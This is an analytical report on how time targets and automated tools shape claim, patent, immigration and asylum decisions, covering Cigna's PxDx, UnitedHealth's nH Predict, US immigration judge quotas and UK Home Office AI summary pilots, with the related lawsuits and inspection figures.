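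In April 2026, ordinary examiners still could not use generative AI for official examination work, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*. Supervisors were testing a system that could help compare inventions with prior art and produce editable drafts with confidence indicators. The USPTO said it would expand access only if the tools improved quality and saved time. By September, AI had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners, and the USPTO was considering software to draft office actions, according to FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*. In October, the acting commissioner for patents said that AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

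Software that drafts the argument for a rejection could reduce the time difference behind the extra grants, because refusing a patent might then take little longer than granting one. But the examiner would be checking a machine's conclusion, and if hurried, she could send out a wrong rejection as easily as she now grants a weak patent.

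## Two US health insurers: 1.2 seconds a claim and a 1% target

Hurried patent examiners tend to approve applications because refusals take longer to write. At the US health insurer Cigna, refusing certain claims was quick because a computer system prepared refusals that a company doctor could sign dozens at a time. At UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, a subsidiary reportedly judged its staff by how closely they followed an algorithm's forecasts. Patients have sued both companies, but neither case had come to trial by August 2026, so the evidence is mainly documents that journalists obtained, interviews with former employees and court filings. The companies dispute much of it.

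### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims without opening the patient's file. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one medically necessary. When a doctor's office bills for something on the list, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed these refusals in batches without seeing patient records. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

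Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 vitamin D blood test in 2021 because of persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by a medical director, because it said the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The decisive information was in the record, so comparing the two codes more carefully would not have helped.

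According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims, apparently over the same period, so three people accounted for most of the total.

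Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard, a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica does not report a quota or a penalty for low numbers, so the scorecard's effect on the doctors is not publicly known. But a doctor who spent six minutes reading one file added one case to the count, and could have added 300 in that time by signing refusals at the average pace of 1.2 seconds.

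The refusals took up so little of the doctors' working hours that lack of time may not have been the main obstacle. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's race and gender. More time per claim would have helped little unless the doctors also had the patients' records.

### Why it used to be cheaper to pay

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, explained the reasoning to ProPublica. Before a traditional refusal, staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer saves money by reviewing small claims one at a time only if

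share of reviews that end in refusal × value of the claim > cost of one review

Suppose a claim is worth $350 and a review costs $300. Unless the insurer refuses more than 86% of the claims it reviews, it is cheaper to pay them all without review. PxDx reduces the cost of a refusal to almost nothing, because 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs 7 cents if the doctor is paid $200 an hour.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. The test helps doctors find nerve damage from diabetes and autoimmune diseases, takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars. According to a company presentation, Cigna was then paying every claim for it without review. Officials estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Individual reviews could have cost more than they saved,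 but signing 17,800 refusals at 1.2 seconds each would take about six hours. Cigna added the test, despite acknowledging in the presentation that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience" and might increase patients' costs.

The saving also depends on how many patients appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal. In the $350 example, refusing 100 claims saves $35,000. If five patients appeal, each appeal costs $300 to handle and all five win, the saving is still $31,750. The actual saving would be lower, because some doctors' offices resubmit the claim with a different code instead of appealing.

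Part of the saving comes from shifting work to patients and their doctors, who have to find wrong refusals if Cigna's doctors do not look for them. Some patients will pay the bill to avoid the trouble. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny every claim and see which ones come back on appeal.

Muney argues that the system lets Cigna refuse claims it always had the right to refuse, some of them for care that could harm the patient, and that everyone gains from lower costs. He also said reviewing each refusal individually would require many more medical directors, and the staffing formula supports this. At five minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours. With 400 usable minutes a day and 40 working days in the two months, Cigna would need about 94 doctors, compared with less than half of one doctor's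 time at 1.2 seconds a claim.

Whether the reviews would be worth their cost depends on how many of the refusals were wrong, which that calculation does not include. Van Terheyden's case is one example, but neither Cigna nor the journalists have published an estimate of how many others were wrong.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna initially called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that media misrepresentations were causing confusion about PxDx. On its website, Cigna made eight points:

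1. PxDx speeds up payment to doctors. A doctor's office can correct the diagnosis code on a refused claim and resubmit it for automatic payment, or appeal.
2. The review happens after treatment, so no patient is denied care.
3. It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
4. The software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
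5. Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused service.
6. The system matches codes, as it has for more than a decade, and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning.
7. Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, and other insurers use similar processes. Unlike Medicare, Cigna has medical directors review the mismatched claims and discuss them with the treating doctor.
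8. The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

The fourth point is compatible with the leaked figures. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims the software checked, it checked about five million in two months. But the 94% measures how often the software found a match. Judging the doctors' review requires the override rate, here the share of mismatched claims that a doctor decided to pay, which Cigna has not published. Nor did it say how long a doctor spends on a claim. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* summarises the company's position that a physician reviews each claim individually and that no more than 50 claims are sent at a time. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds a claim, a doctor would finish a batch of 50 in one minute.

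Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI, though matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The distinction hardly affects the quality of the review, because a doctor who signs without looking is equally ineffective whether a neural network or a lookup table produced the refusal.

ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims with the wrong codes but does not refuse them on medical grounds. A clerk or a computer can send back a claim with a billing mistake, but many states require a doctor to judge what the patient needed. The letter to van Terheyden gave a medical reason and carried a doctor's signature, which makes it hard to treat the refusal as a billing matter.

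The patients suing Cigna allege that it funds some of the plans it administers, so it would keep the savings on those plans.

### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and others sued in Connecticut the same year. In the California case, the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" and that patients got an automated one. In its motion to dismiss the case, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

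In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue: claims that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employer benefit plans, and some claims under California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because its doctors used the algorithm. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Drozd held that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

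The judge dismissed the claims for the refused benefits themselves because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he let them try again. He removed three of the six patients from the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims.

At that stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had signed without looking. His reasoning rests on the wording of Cigna's plans, not on a minimum review time or on the state laws on insurers' use of AI, which a later section covers. An insurer whose plans promised no decision by a doctor might therefore not face the same problem.

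By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked for more time in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, because they had scheduled one of Cigna's main witnesses for 13 to 15 October. Under the proposed timetable, the patients would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in the same position, and the last written arguments on that request would be due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The Connecticut case is running at the same time and shares Cigna's witnesses and many of the documents.

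### An algorithm that predicts when patients can go home

The UnitedHealth case concerns nursing-home stays, which can cost patients more than $10,000 a month. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Under traditional Medicare, someone who has spent three days in hospital is typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this recovery care for several insurers.

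Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million patients, based on diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and sets a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news outlet STAT described the algorithm in a 2023 series reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

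The algorithm predicted a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days earlier, a naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction in stating that she no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

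Dolores Millam, who was insured by UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in 2020. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted end date. She stayed nearly three months, and the bill came to almost $40,000. She won her appeal before a judge.

Journalists chose these cases because they went badly, so the cases do not show how often the algorithm is wrong. Shorter stays can also be good for patients. Ross and Herman note that nursing homes had for decades kept people as long as possible and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth and has since sold his stake, says the idea is to remove this waste. A forecast based on similar patients could help do that if staff were free to depart from it.

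### How an adherence target differs from a quota

According to documents that STAT obtained, they were not. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Those who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork for her daily caseload.

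A reviewer under a quota can still override an automated decision if she works quickly or stays late, but an adherence target counts each override against her. Extra hours, smaller caseloads and better records may help her see that a patient needs another week of care, but acting on that makes her figures worse.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to every patient separately, a case manager could not add a single day to any stay predicted to last less than 100 days. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an award entry for the STAT series, calls it an "overall target", which suggests an average across many patients. In that case

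highest share of stays extended = target × average predicted stay ÷ average extension

Suppose the average prediction is 17 days, and a patient who needs longer than predicted needs another week.

| Target | Leeway for one 17-day stay | Highest share of stays a case manager can extend by a week |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 12 hours | 7.3% |
| Within 1% | 4 hours | 2.4% |

The real predictions and extensions may differ, but whatever the figures, lowering the target from 3% to 1% removes two-thirds of the room to disagree with the algorithm. If the algorithm underestimates the needs of one patient in ten, a case manager with a 1% target can correct about a quarter of those errors. She could correct more only by sending other patients home earlier than predicted, and an average target that allows this trade is arguably worse than an outright ban on extensions.

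A target like this also makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. Managers would normally test a forecast by comparing predicted with actual stays, but if staff have to end coverage on the predicted day, the two will match even when the patient was not ready to leave.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth deny that the algorithm decides anything. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only" and help plan a patient's discharge. When the lawsuit began, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

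That could be true even if the target existed, because case managers could feel pressure to follow the prediction while a physician formally issued each refusal. Walter's records suggest that a physician sometimes relied on the prediction too, although her case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought the company. The strongest evidence for the target is the documents STAT obtained, and UnitedHealth has denied in court the passage of the complaint that describes the target.

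### Why 90% is not an error rate

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients later joined. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) claims that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The complaint later explains that this widely repeated figure is the rate at which refusals are reversed. The patients believe that more than 90% are reversed through an internal appeal or a hearing before a federal administrative law judge. They say this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they cannot yet prove.

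Appeals can reveal errors only in the refusals that patients appeal. The complaint says that about 0.2% of patients appeal and that 90% of appeals succeed. If both figures are correct, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 refusals, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked ones were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. In general, if a share a of refusals is appealed and a share s of appeals succeeds, the share of wrong refusals lies between a × s and 1 − a × (1 − s).

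| Share of refusals appealed | Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |

Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the 90% too high for refusals in general. But some of the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because it comes from an analysis of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

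Other details of the complaint further weaken the 90% figure. It alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives up or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company did not want to contest the case. The figure also leaves out appeals to quality improvement organisations, independent bodies that hear an early stage of Medicare appeals. Plaintiffs Glennette Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry appealed to these bodies repeatedly and, by the complaint's account, mostly lost.

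Even an accurate figure for wrong refusals would not be the algorithm's error rate, which would also have to account for the stays whose length it predicted correctly and those it overestimated, which nobody appeals. A refusal may also be wrong because a person misread the file.

A high reversal rate is still a warning. If nine out of ten appeals really succeed, an insurer acting in good faith would want to know how many patients who did not appeal would have won. It could have independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed refusals, much as cytology laboratories rescreen some of the slides that screeners passed as normal.

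A 2024 Senate investigation found stronger evidence that the decisions changed. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for recovery care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not show how many of the additional refusals were wrong, or how much of it came from the algorithm and how much from naviHealth's management.

### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit could reveal

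In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It left the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty to deal fairly with members under them, so this case, like Cigna's, depends partly on what the insurer promised.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents within 21 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that she granted the patients' requests fully or partly in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth had to produce its policies on recovery-care claims since January 2017, all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, and records of its internal AI review board. It also had to name the medical directors and care coordinators involved in refusals for 300 patients.

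The order also covers the performance evaluations and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors, which are probably the most useful documents on the 1% target. They could show whether UnitedHealth scored staff on agreement with the algorithm and whether the score affected their pay. The judge refused a request for all employee disciplinary records, which may make it harder to check the claim that the company fired people over the target. She also refused access to the algorithm's source code, but the code would reveal little about how managers used its predictions.

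UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 10 August, seeks to add a defence against the patients' new argument about damages. The patients suggest that the company overstated how much care its members would use when it submitted its prices to Medicare for approval, which UnitedHealth denies. According to the motion, neither side had yet questioned witnesses under oath, the patients would not ask to represent a wider class for another five or six months, and the trial was more than 18 months away.

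## Asylum and immigration decisions: completion targets, dashboards and AI summaries

The US Justice Department emailed its targets for immigration judges to every judge in March 2018, and an association of immigration lawyers published them within days. Journalists had to obtain internal documents to learn of UnitedHealth's adherence target. Immigration judges decide whether people the government wants to deport may stay, including people who ask for asylum because they fear persecution at home. The judges work for the department, not the independent courts, so it can set their workload and dismiss them. No software recommends a decision to them. In the UK, Home Office caseworkers decide asylum claims and now have AI tools that summarise interviews and search policy documents.

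### A quota of 700 cases a year

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts, set out the targets in *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics* (2018), an email and performance plan. From October 2018, a judge had to meet each of three standards to earn a satisfactory rating.

| Measure | Satisfactory | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed in a year | 700 or more | Between 560 and 700 | Fewer than 560 |
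| Remand rate | Below 15% | 15% to 20% | Above 20% |
| Six deadline benchmarks | At least half met | More than half missed | Any one missed by a wide margin |

A remand is an order from the immigration appeal board or a federal appeals court that sends a case back to the judge. One benchmark was to finish 95% of merits hearings, where the judge hears the evidence, on the first scheduled day.

EOIR's director, James McHenry, told judges that a dashboard would let them follow their figures in real time. The judges' union contract required EOIR to report to them regularly on any numerical standard, so the dashboard partly protected them from surprise ratings. It also showed them their count all year, while Cigna's doctors received their scorecards monthly. Matthew Hoppock requested copies of the dashboards under freedom of information law. His request, *"Performance Dashboard" for each Immigration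 Judge*, describes a display on each judge's work computer of the cases completed so far that year. EOIR did not release any copies.

With the working year that Ostrom and colleagues assumed for judges in Maine, a quota of 700 cases leaves about 1 hour and 50 minutes for each. This was hardly a change for the average judge, as CBS News' *Trump imposes production quotas for immigration judges* gives the department's figure of 678 cases a year before the quota. The quota demanded more of judges with unusually difficult cases, because it applied the same number to everyone. Brookings' *New DOJ policy encourages immigration judges to cut corners* points out that the department had no case weights, which other courts use to count a demanding case as more work than a simple one. A contested asylum claim therefore counted the same as an order against someone who had not come to court.

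### More removal orders after the quota

Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of immigration decisions from before and after the quota took effect, using matching to make the two groups similar. After the quota, judges ordered removal at significantly higher rates, both on the merits and in absentia (when the person was absent or late for the hearing). According to ProMarket, about 5,000 more people were ordered removed in absentia in the first year.

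A shortage of time could explain this rise, because an order in absentia completes a case without a hearing on the evidence, while rescheduling the hearing does not complete it. It is less clear why a quota would increase removals on the merits, since granting asylum also completes a case. One possible reason is that about 40% of the people in these courts had no lawyer, according to Brookings, and judges often adjourned for months so they could look for one. The quota and the benchmark for finishing on the first day both gave judges a reason to go ahead instead, and people without lawyers presumably lose more often.

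Judges also knew which outcome the administration preferred. Blasingame and colleagues interpret their results as judges complying with the president's goals, which could happen without any shortage of time. According to *Deportation by Design*, Political Science Now's summary of the study, judges who missed the targets risked an improvement plan and ultimately their jobs. The quota also applied to all judges from the same date, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and any other policy that changed in late 2018 could have contributed to the rise in removal orders. Frakes and Wasserman had stronger evidence on patents because examiners' hours shrank at different times for different people. The immigration study is good evidence that removal orders rose after the quota, but it cannot separate the effects of hurry and political pressure.

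Of the three measures, only the remand limit addressed whether decisions were sound. It depended on someone appealing, and a person who has no lawyer or has missed the hearing is probably less likely to appeal.

### The department's case for targets

The department's main argument was the backlog, which stood at about 650,000 cases in late 2017. It also had some outside support from a Government Accountability Office report, quoted in Mother Jones' *Sessions* (2018), which recommended case completion goals so that EOIR could monitor its own performance. Monitoring the courts' performance doesn't require rating individual judges by their totals. Government Executive's *Trump Administration Bucks Report to Institute Quotas at Immigration Courts* (2018) describes another report on the courts, which recommended a review system that "emphasizes process over outcomes" and did not mention quotas.

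In a later memo, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, EOIR's acting director, Owen (2025), argues more broadly that almost every American trial court uses time standards or completion measures, and that these help EOIR decide cases fairly, quickly and uniformly. The memo's examples are mostly deadlines and reporting duties for courts, and requiring each judge to complete a set number of cases a year to keep a good rating goes further than these.

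Uniformity between judges is a reasonable aim. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) discusses earlier studies that found large differences in asylum grant rates between judges in the same court, even though the court assigns their cases at random. A completion quota does not directly address these differences, because grants and refusals count equally toward it.

### Faster courts without individual quotas

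EOIR revoked the individual measures on 19 October 2021, under the Biden administration. In September 2025, under the second Trump administration, Owen wrote that EOIR was not restoring them "at the present time". Owen instead introduced targets for whole courts, such as finishing 95% of ordinary removal cases within 60 days for people in detention and within a year for others. A former judge quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'* called the targets unachievable and cruel for judges in understaffed courts.

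Owen objects to calling the 2018 measures "quotas" and argues that the criticism was overblown, because 735 judges completed an average of 958 cases each in the 2024 financial year with no individual target. This shows that 700 cases a year was achievable with that year's mix of cases, but not that the decisions were sound. It also weakens the case for a quota, since judges exceeded 700 on average without one.

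Firings and staff losses also gave judges reasons to hurry. NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026) reports that the administration fired nearly 100 judges in 2025. The number of permanent judges fell from 726 in February 2025 to 553 a year later, despite new hires. The courts also lost more than 400 legal assistants, attorney advisers and administrative specialists, whose work judges otherwise have to do themselves. Some of the fired judges believe they lost their jobs for granting asylum too often. The department says that judges had been too lenient under the previous administration and that it is restoring integrity to the system. Owen's memo states that performance ratings do not limit the Attorney General's power to decide who remains a judge, so a high completion count offers little protection.

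The department then hired quickly. CBS News' *Trump administration onboards largest-ever class of new immigration judges* reports that 82 judges joined in May 2026, bringing the total back towards 700. In October, EOIR (2026) announced that the courts had completed nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 financial year and cut the backlog by more than 678,000 since January 2025.

If the courts had averaged 700 judges over that year, which is probably too high, each judge would have completed about 1,390 cases. On the Maine working year, that leaves 56 minutes per case, half of what the old quota implied. The average is a poor guide to the length of a contested hearing, because temporary judges did some of the work and the total includes cases that judges terminated without deciding whether the person could stay. It does show that a department without a formal quota can reduce the time per case well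 below what such a quota would imply.

### Clearing the UK backlog

In December 2022, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to "abolish" a backlog of 92,000 older asylum claims within a year, according to The Sunday Post. The Refugee Council's *The asylum backlog and asylum accommodation* (2023) calculated halfway through that year that this would take more than 10,600 decisions a month. According to the immigration law service EIN, the plan was to raise each caseworker's output from four decisions to twelve, and the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration said staff had reached about ten.

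The UK government says it met the target and cleared 112,000 cases in 2023. The Home Office's *How many people do we grant protection to?* attributes the increase to more staff, simpler guidance, shorter interviews and a faster process for clearly well-founded claims.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who reviews the Home Office's work, also found drawbacks. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers the 2023 drive, reports that 22% of all decisions since June 2022 were withdrawals, in which the Home Office closes a claim without deciding whether the person needs protection. Only one of these withdrawals had undergone a formal quality check. Like an order in absentia, a withdrawal counts as a completed case but takes little of a caseworker's time.

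The Home Office checks a sample of asylum decisions and aims for at least 75% to be satisfactory. Asian Lite's *Only half of asylum decisions meet its quality standards* (2024) reports that 72% were satisfactory in 2022/23 and 52% in 2023/24, when most of the backlog was cleared. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) gives lower figures for the main adult teams, probably because they exclude several specialist teams.

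| Twelve months | Satisfactory | Serious errors, but outcome probably right | Outcome probably wrong, or a failure on matters such as safeguarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The last two periods overlap. The Home Office's figure for the last one is 62%, which the inspectors could not reconcile with theirs. By either figure, quality was recovering but still below target.

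The share of decisions that checkers considered wrong hardly changed, which could mean that hurried caseworkers made more mistakes in their reasoning but reached much the same outcomes. Some evidence suggests that the checks miss wrong outcomes. In August and September 2025, a senior casework team reviewed 47 grants of asylum and found too little evidence for the decision in 37 of them, so those grants were likely to be incorrect. ICIBI calls this small exercise limited, but it shows that hasty decisions can favour the applicant too.

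In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) says that the Home Office has delayed publishing its 2024/25 quality data while it reviews the method and thresholds. ICIBI reports a proposal to describe the table's middle column as "correct decisions with errors". Counting those decisions together with the satisfactory ones would give a 94% success rate for the latest period without any change in the decisions.

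### Why quality fell

The inspectors blame the emphasis on output and several other changes that came with it. The Home Office recruited more than 800 caseworkers between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job needs, and it shortened their training. ICIBI notes that the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) also concluded that the lower recruitment standards had harmed the quality of decisions.

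ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, for 2020 and 2021, reports that staff were already describing a culture focused on targets before 2023 and said they had no time to consider the "face behind the case". Yet between July 2019 and December 2020, the office met its 75% standard in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others, so this pressure alone cannot explain the later fall. Inexperienced staff, tripled output and shorter interviews came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

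The clearest evidence about the effect of time limits comes from asylum interviews. In 2023, the Home Office introduced a two-hour model for the main interview, which previously had no time limit. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. Under the old arrangements, 2.1% of interviews needed a further one, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. The rules for arranging a second interview had also changed, but some of the time saved was clearly needed later for further interviews. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary, and that interviews had averaged two hours and one minute.

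New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022/23 to well over 29,000 in 2023/24. More decisions produce more appeals even if quality is constant, so the rise doesn't measure errors. Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats* reports that 37% of appeals ended because the applicant or the Home Office withdrew. It argues that applicants have little reason to give up, so many of these were probably refusals that the Home Office could not defend. Nobody publishes the reasons for withdrawal. In 2024, a Home Office unit reviewed some refusals before they reached a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew rather than defended, 74% were withdrawn because the decision was wrong or partly flawed. ICIBI says more work is needed to establish whether poorer decisions are causing more losses on appeal. Since changing its case system, the Home Office had been unable to tell its teams how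 their decisions fared on appeal, so caseworkers could not learn from the results.

### What the AI tools saved in the pilots

The Home Office tested two AI tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in an applicant's country from the Home Office's own policy notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who used each tool with colleagues who did not.

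| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries cut the time staff spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. If the two tools' savings can be added together, the total would be an hour per case, but the Home Office tested the tools in different offices and never in combination. Participants logged their own cases, and the offices were chosen because they were available, so the Home Office treats the figures as only indicative.

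Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left something out. The reported saving does not appear to include their time. Only 26 users answered a survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Policy search did better, with 79% of 39 respondents confident that it represented the policy notes accurately.

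The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that similar shares passed its quality checks. It does not give the sample sizes. It had already removed the faulty summaries, so the result doesn't show how caseworkers would handle them. All 11 people interviewed about the summary tool said it had not influenced their decisions, but people seldom notice when a suggested answer has anchored them.

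### Checking a summary

A caseworker can check a summary only against the interview transcript, and reading the transcript is the work that the summary was meant to shorten. She can find a false statement by looking up the relevant passage, although the summaries in the pilot didn't include references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A missing fact is harder to catch, because nothing in the summary points to it. If a summary leaves out the applicant's account of a second arrest, only someone who reads the whole transcript or remembers the interview will know.

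If 9 in 100 summaries are faulty, as in the pilot, a caseworker has to read all 100 transcripts to find every faulty one. Each transcript takes 72 minutes at her old pace, and she also has to read the summary, so she saves time only if she reads faster or reads less.

Relying on an AI summary need not be careless. The Home Office describes the tool as a way of refamiliarising caseworkers with a case, and someone who interviewed the applicant last week can use the summary as a reminder and notice if it omits, say, a second arrest. In ICIBI's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also makes the decision. But caseworkers typically leave after about 11 months, and annual attrition was 42% in 2024/25. A caseworker who inherits a file has no memory of the interview, so she relies more on the summary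 and is less able to spot its errors.

In a second answer, *Asylum* (2026), Norris said that staff must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The Home Office now samples only 2% of decisions for these routine checks, down from an earlier target of 3.5%. He does not mention specialists reviewing each summary in advance, as they did in the pilot. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools, Alsherif and Deen (2026) say that staff do not have to verify AI outputs against the source. Both statements could be true, because staff could be required to read the transcript without being required to compare the summary with it. If staff follow the minister's rule in full, much of the 23-minute saving may disappear.

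Alsherif and Deen add that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. Applicants are the most likely to notice an omission. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, both tools write new text instead of indexing the original, and so filter what the caseworker sees.

### Where the saved minutes went

The policy search tool had reached every main asylum office by July 2025, and that month managers raised caseworkers' productivity targets. ICIBI does not give the size of the increase or indicate that managers based it on the tool. A later time-and-motion study supported the new targets, but ICIBI does not say whether the staff it timed used policy search. If they did, the targets already include the time the tool saves.

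In ICIBI's survey, which closed in early August 2025, 56% of caseworkers had not used any AI tool, so the higher target gave them less time per case with no AI savings to offset it. Those who used the policy search tool might still have gained time. Suppose a caseworker spends ten hours on a claim and the tool saves her the full 37 minutes. She has time to spare only if her target rises by less than about 6.6%.

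Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level. 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. Senior managers told inspectors that the targets were achievable and that quality mattered as much as quantity, but none of the main offices was meeting its quality target when the output targets were raised.

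The summary tool became operational in April 2026, so the time it saves cannot explain targets set in July 2025. The Home Office has not published figures showing whether caseworkers have kept any of that time since the tool was introduced. Its evaluation recommended a full study after rollout, which could show this if it recorded both time per case and output targets.

Inspectors also found evidence that some caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT, which the Home Office had not approved for this work, in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents.

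## Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS: savings counted before the decisions were tested

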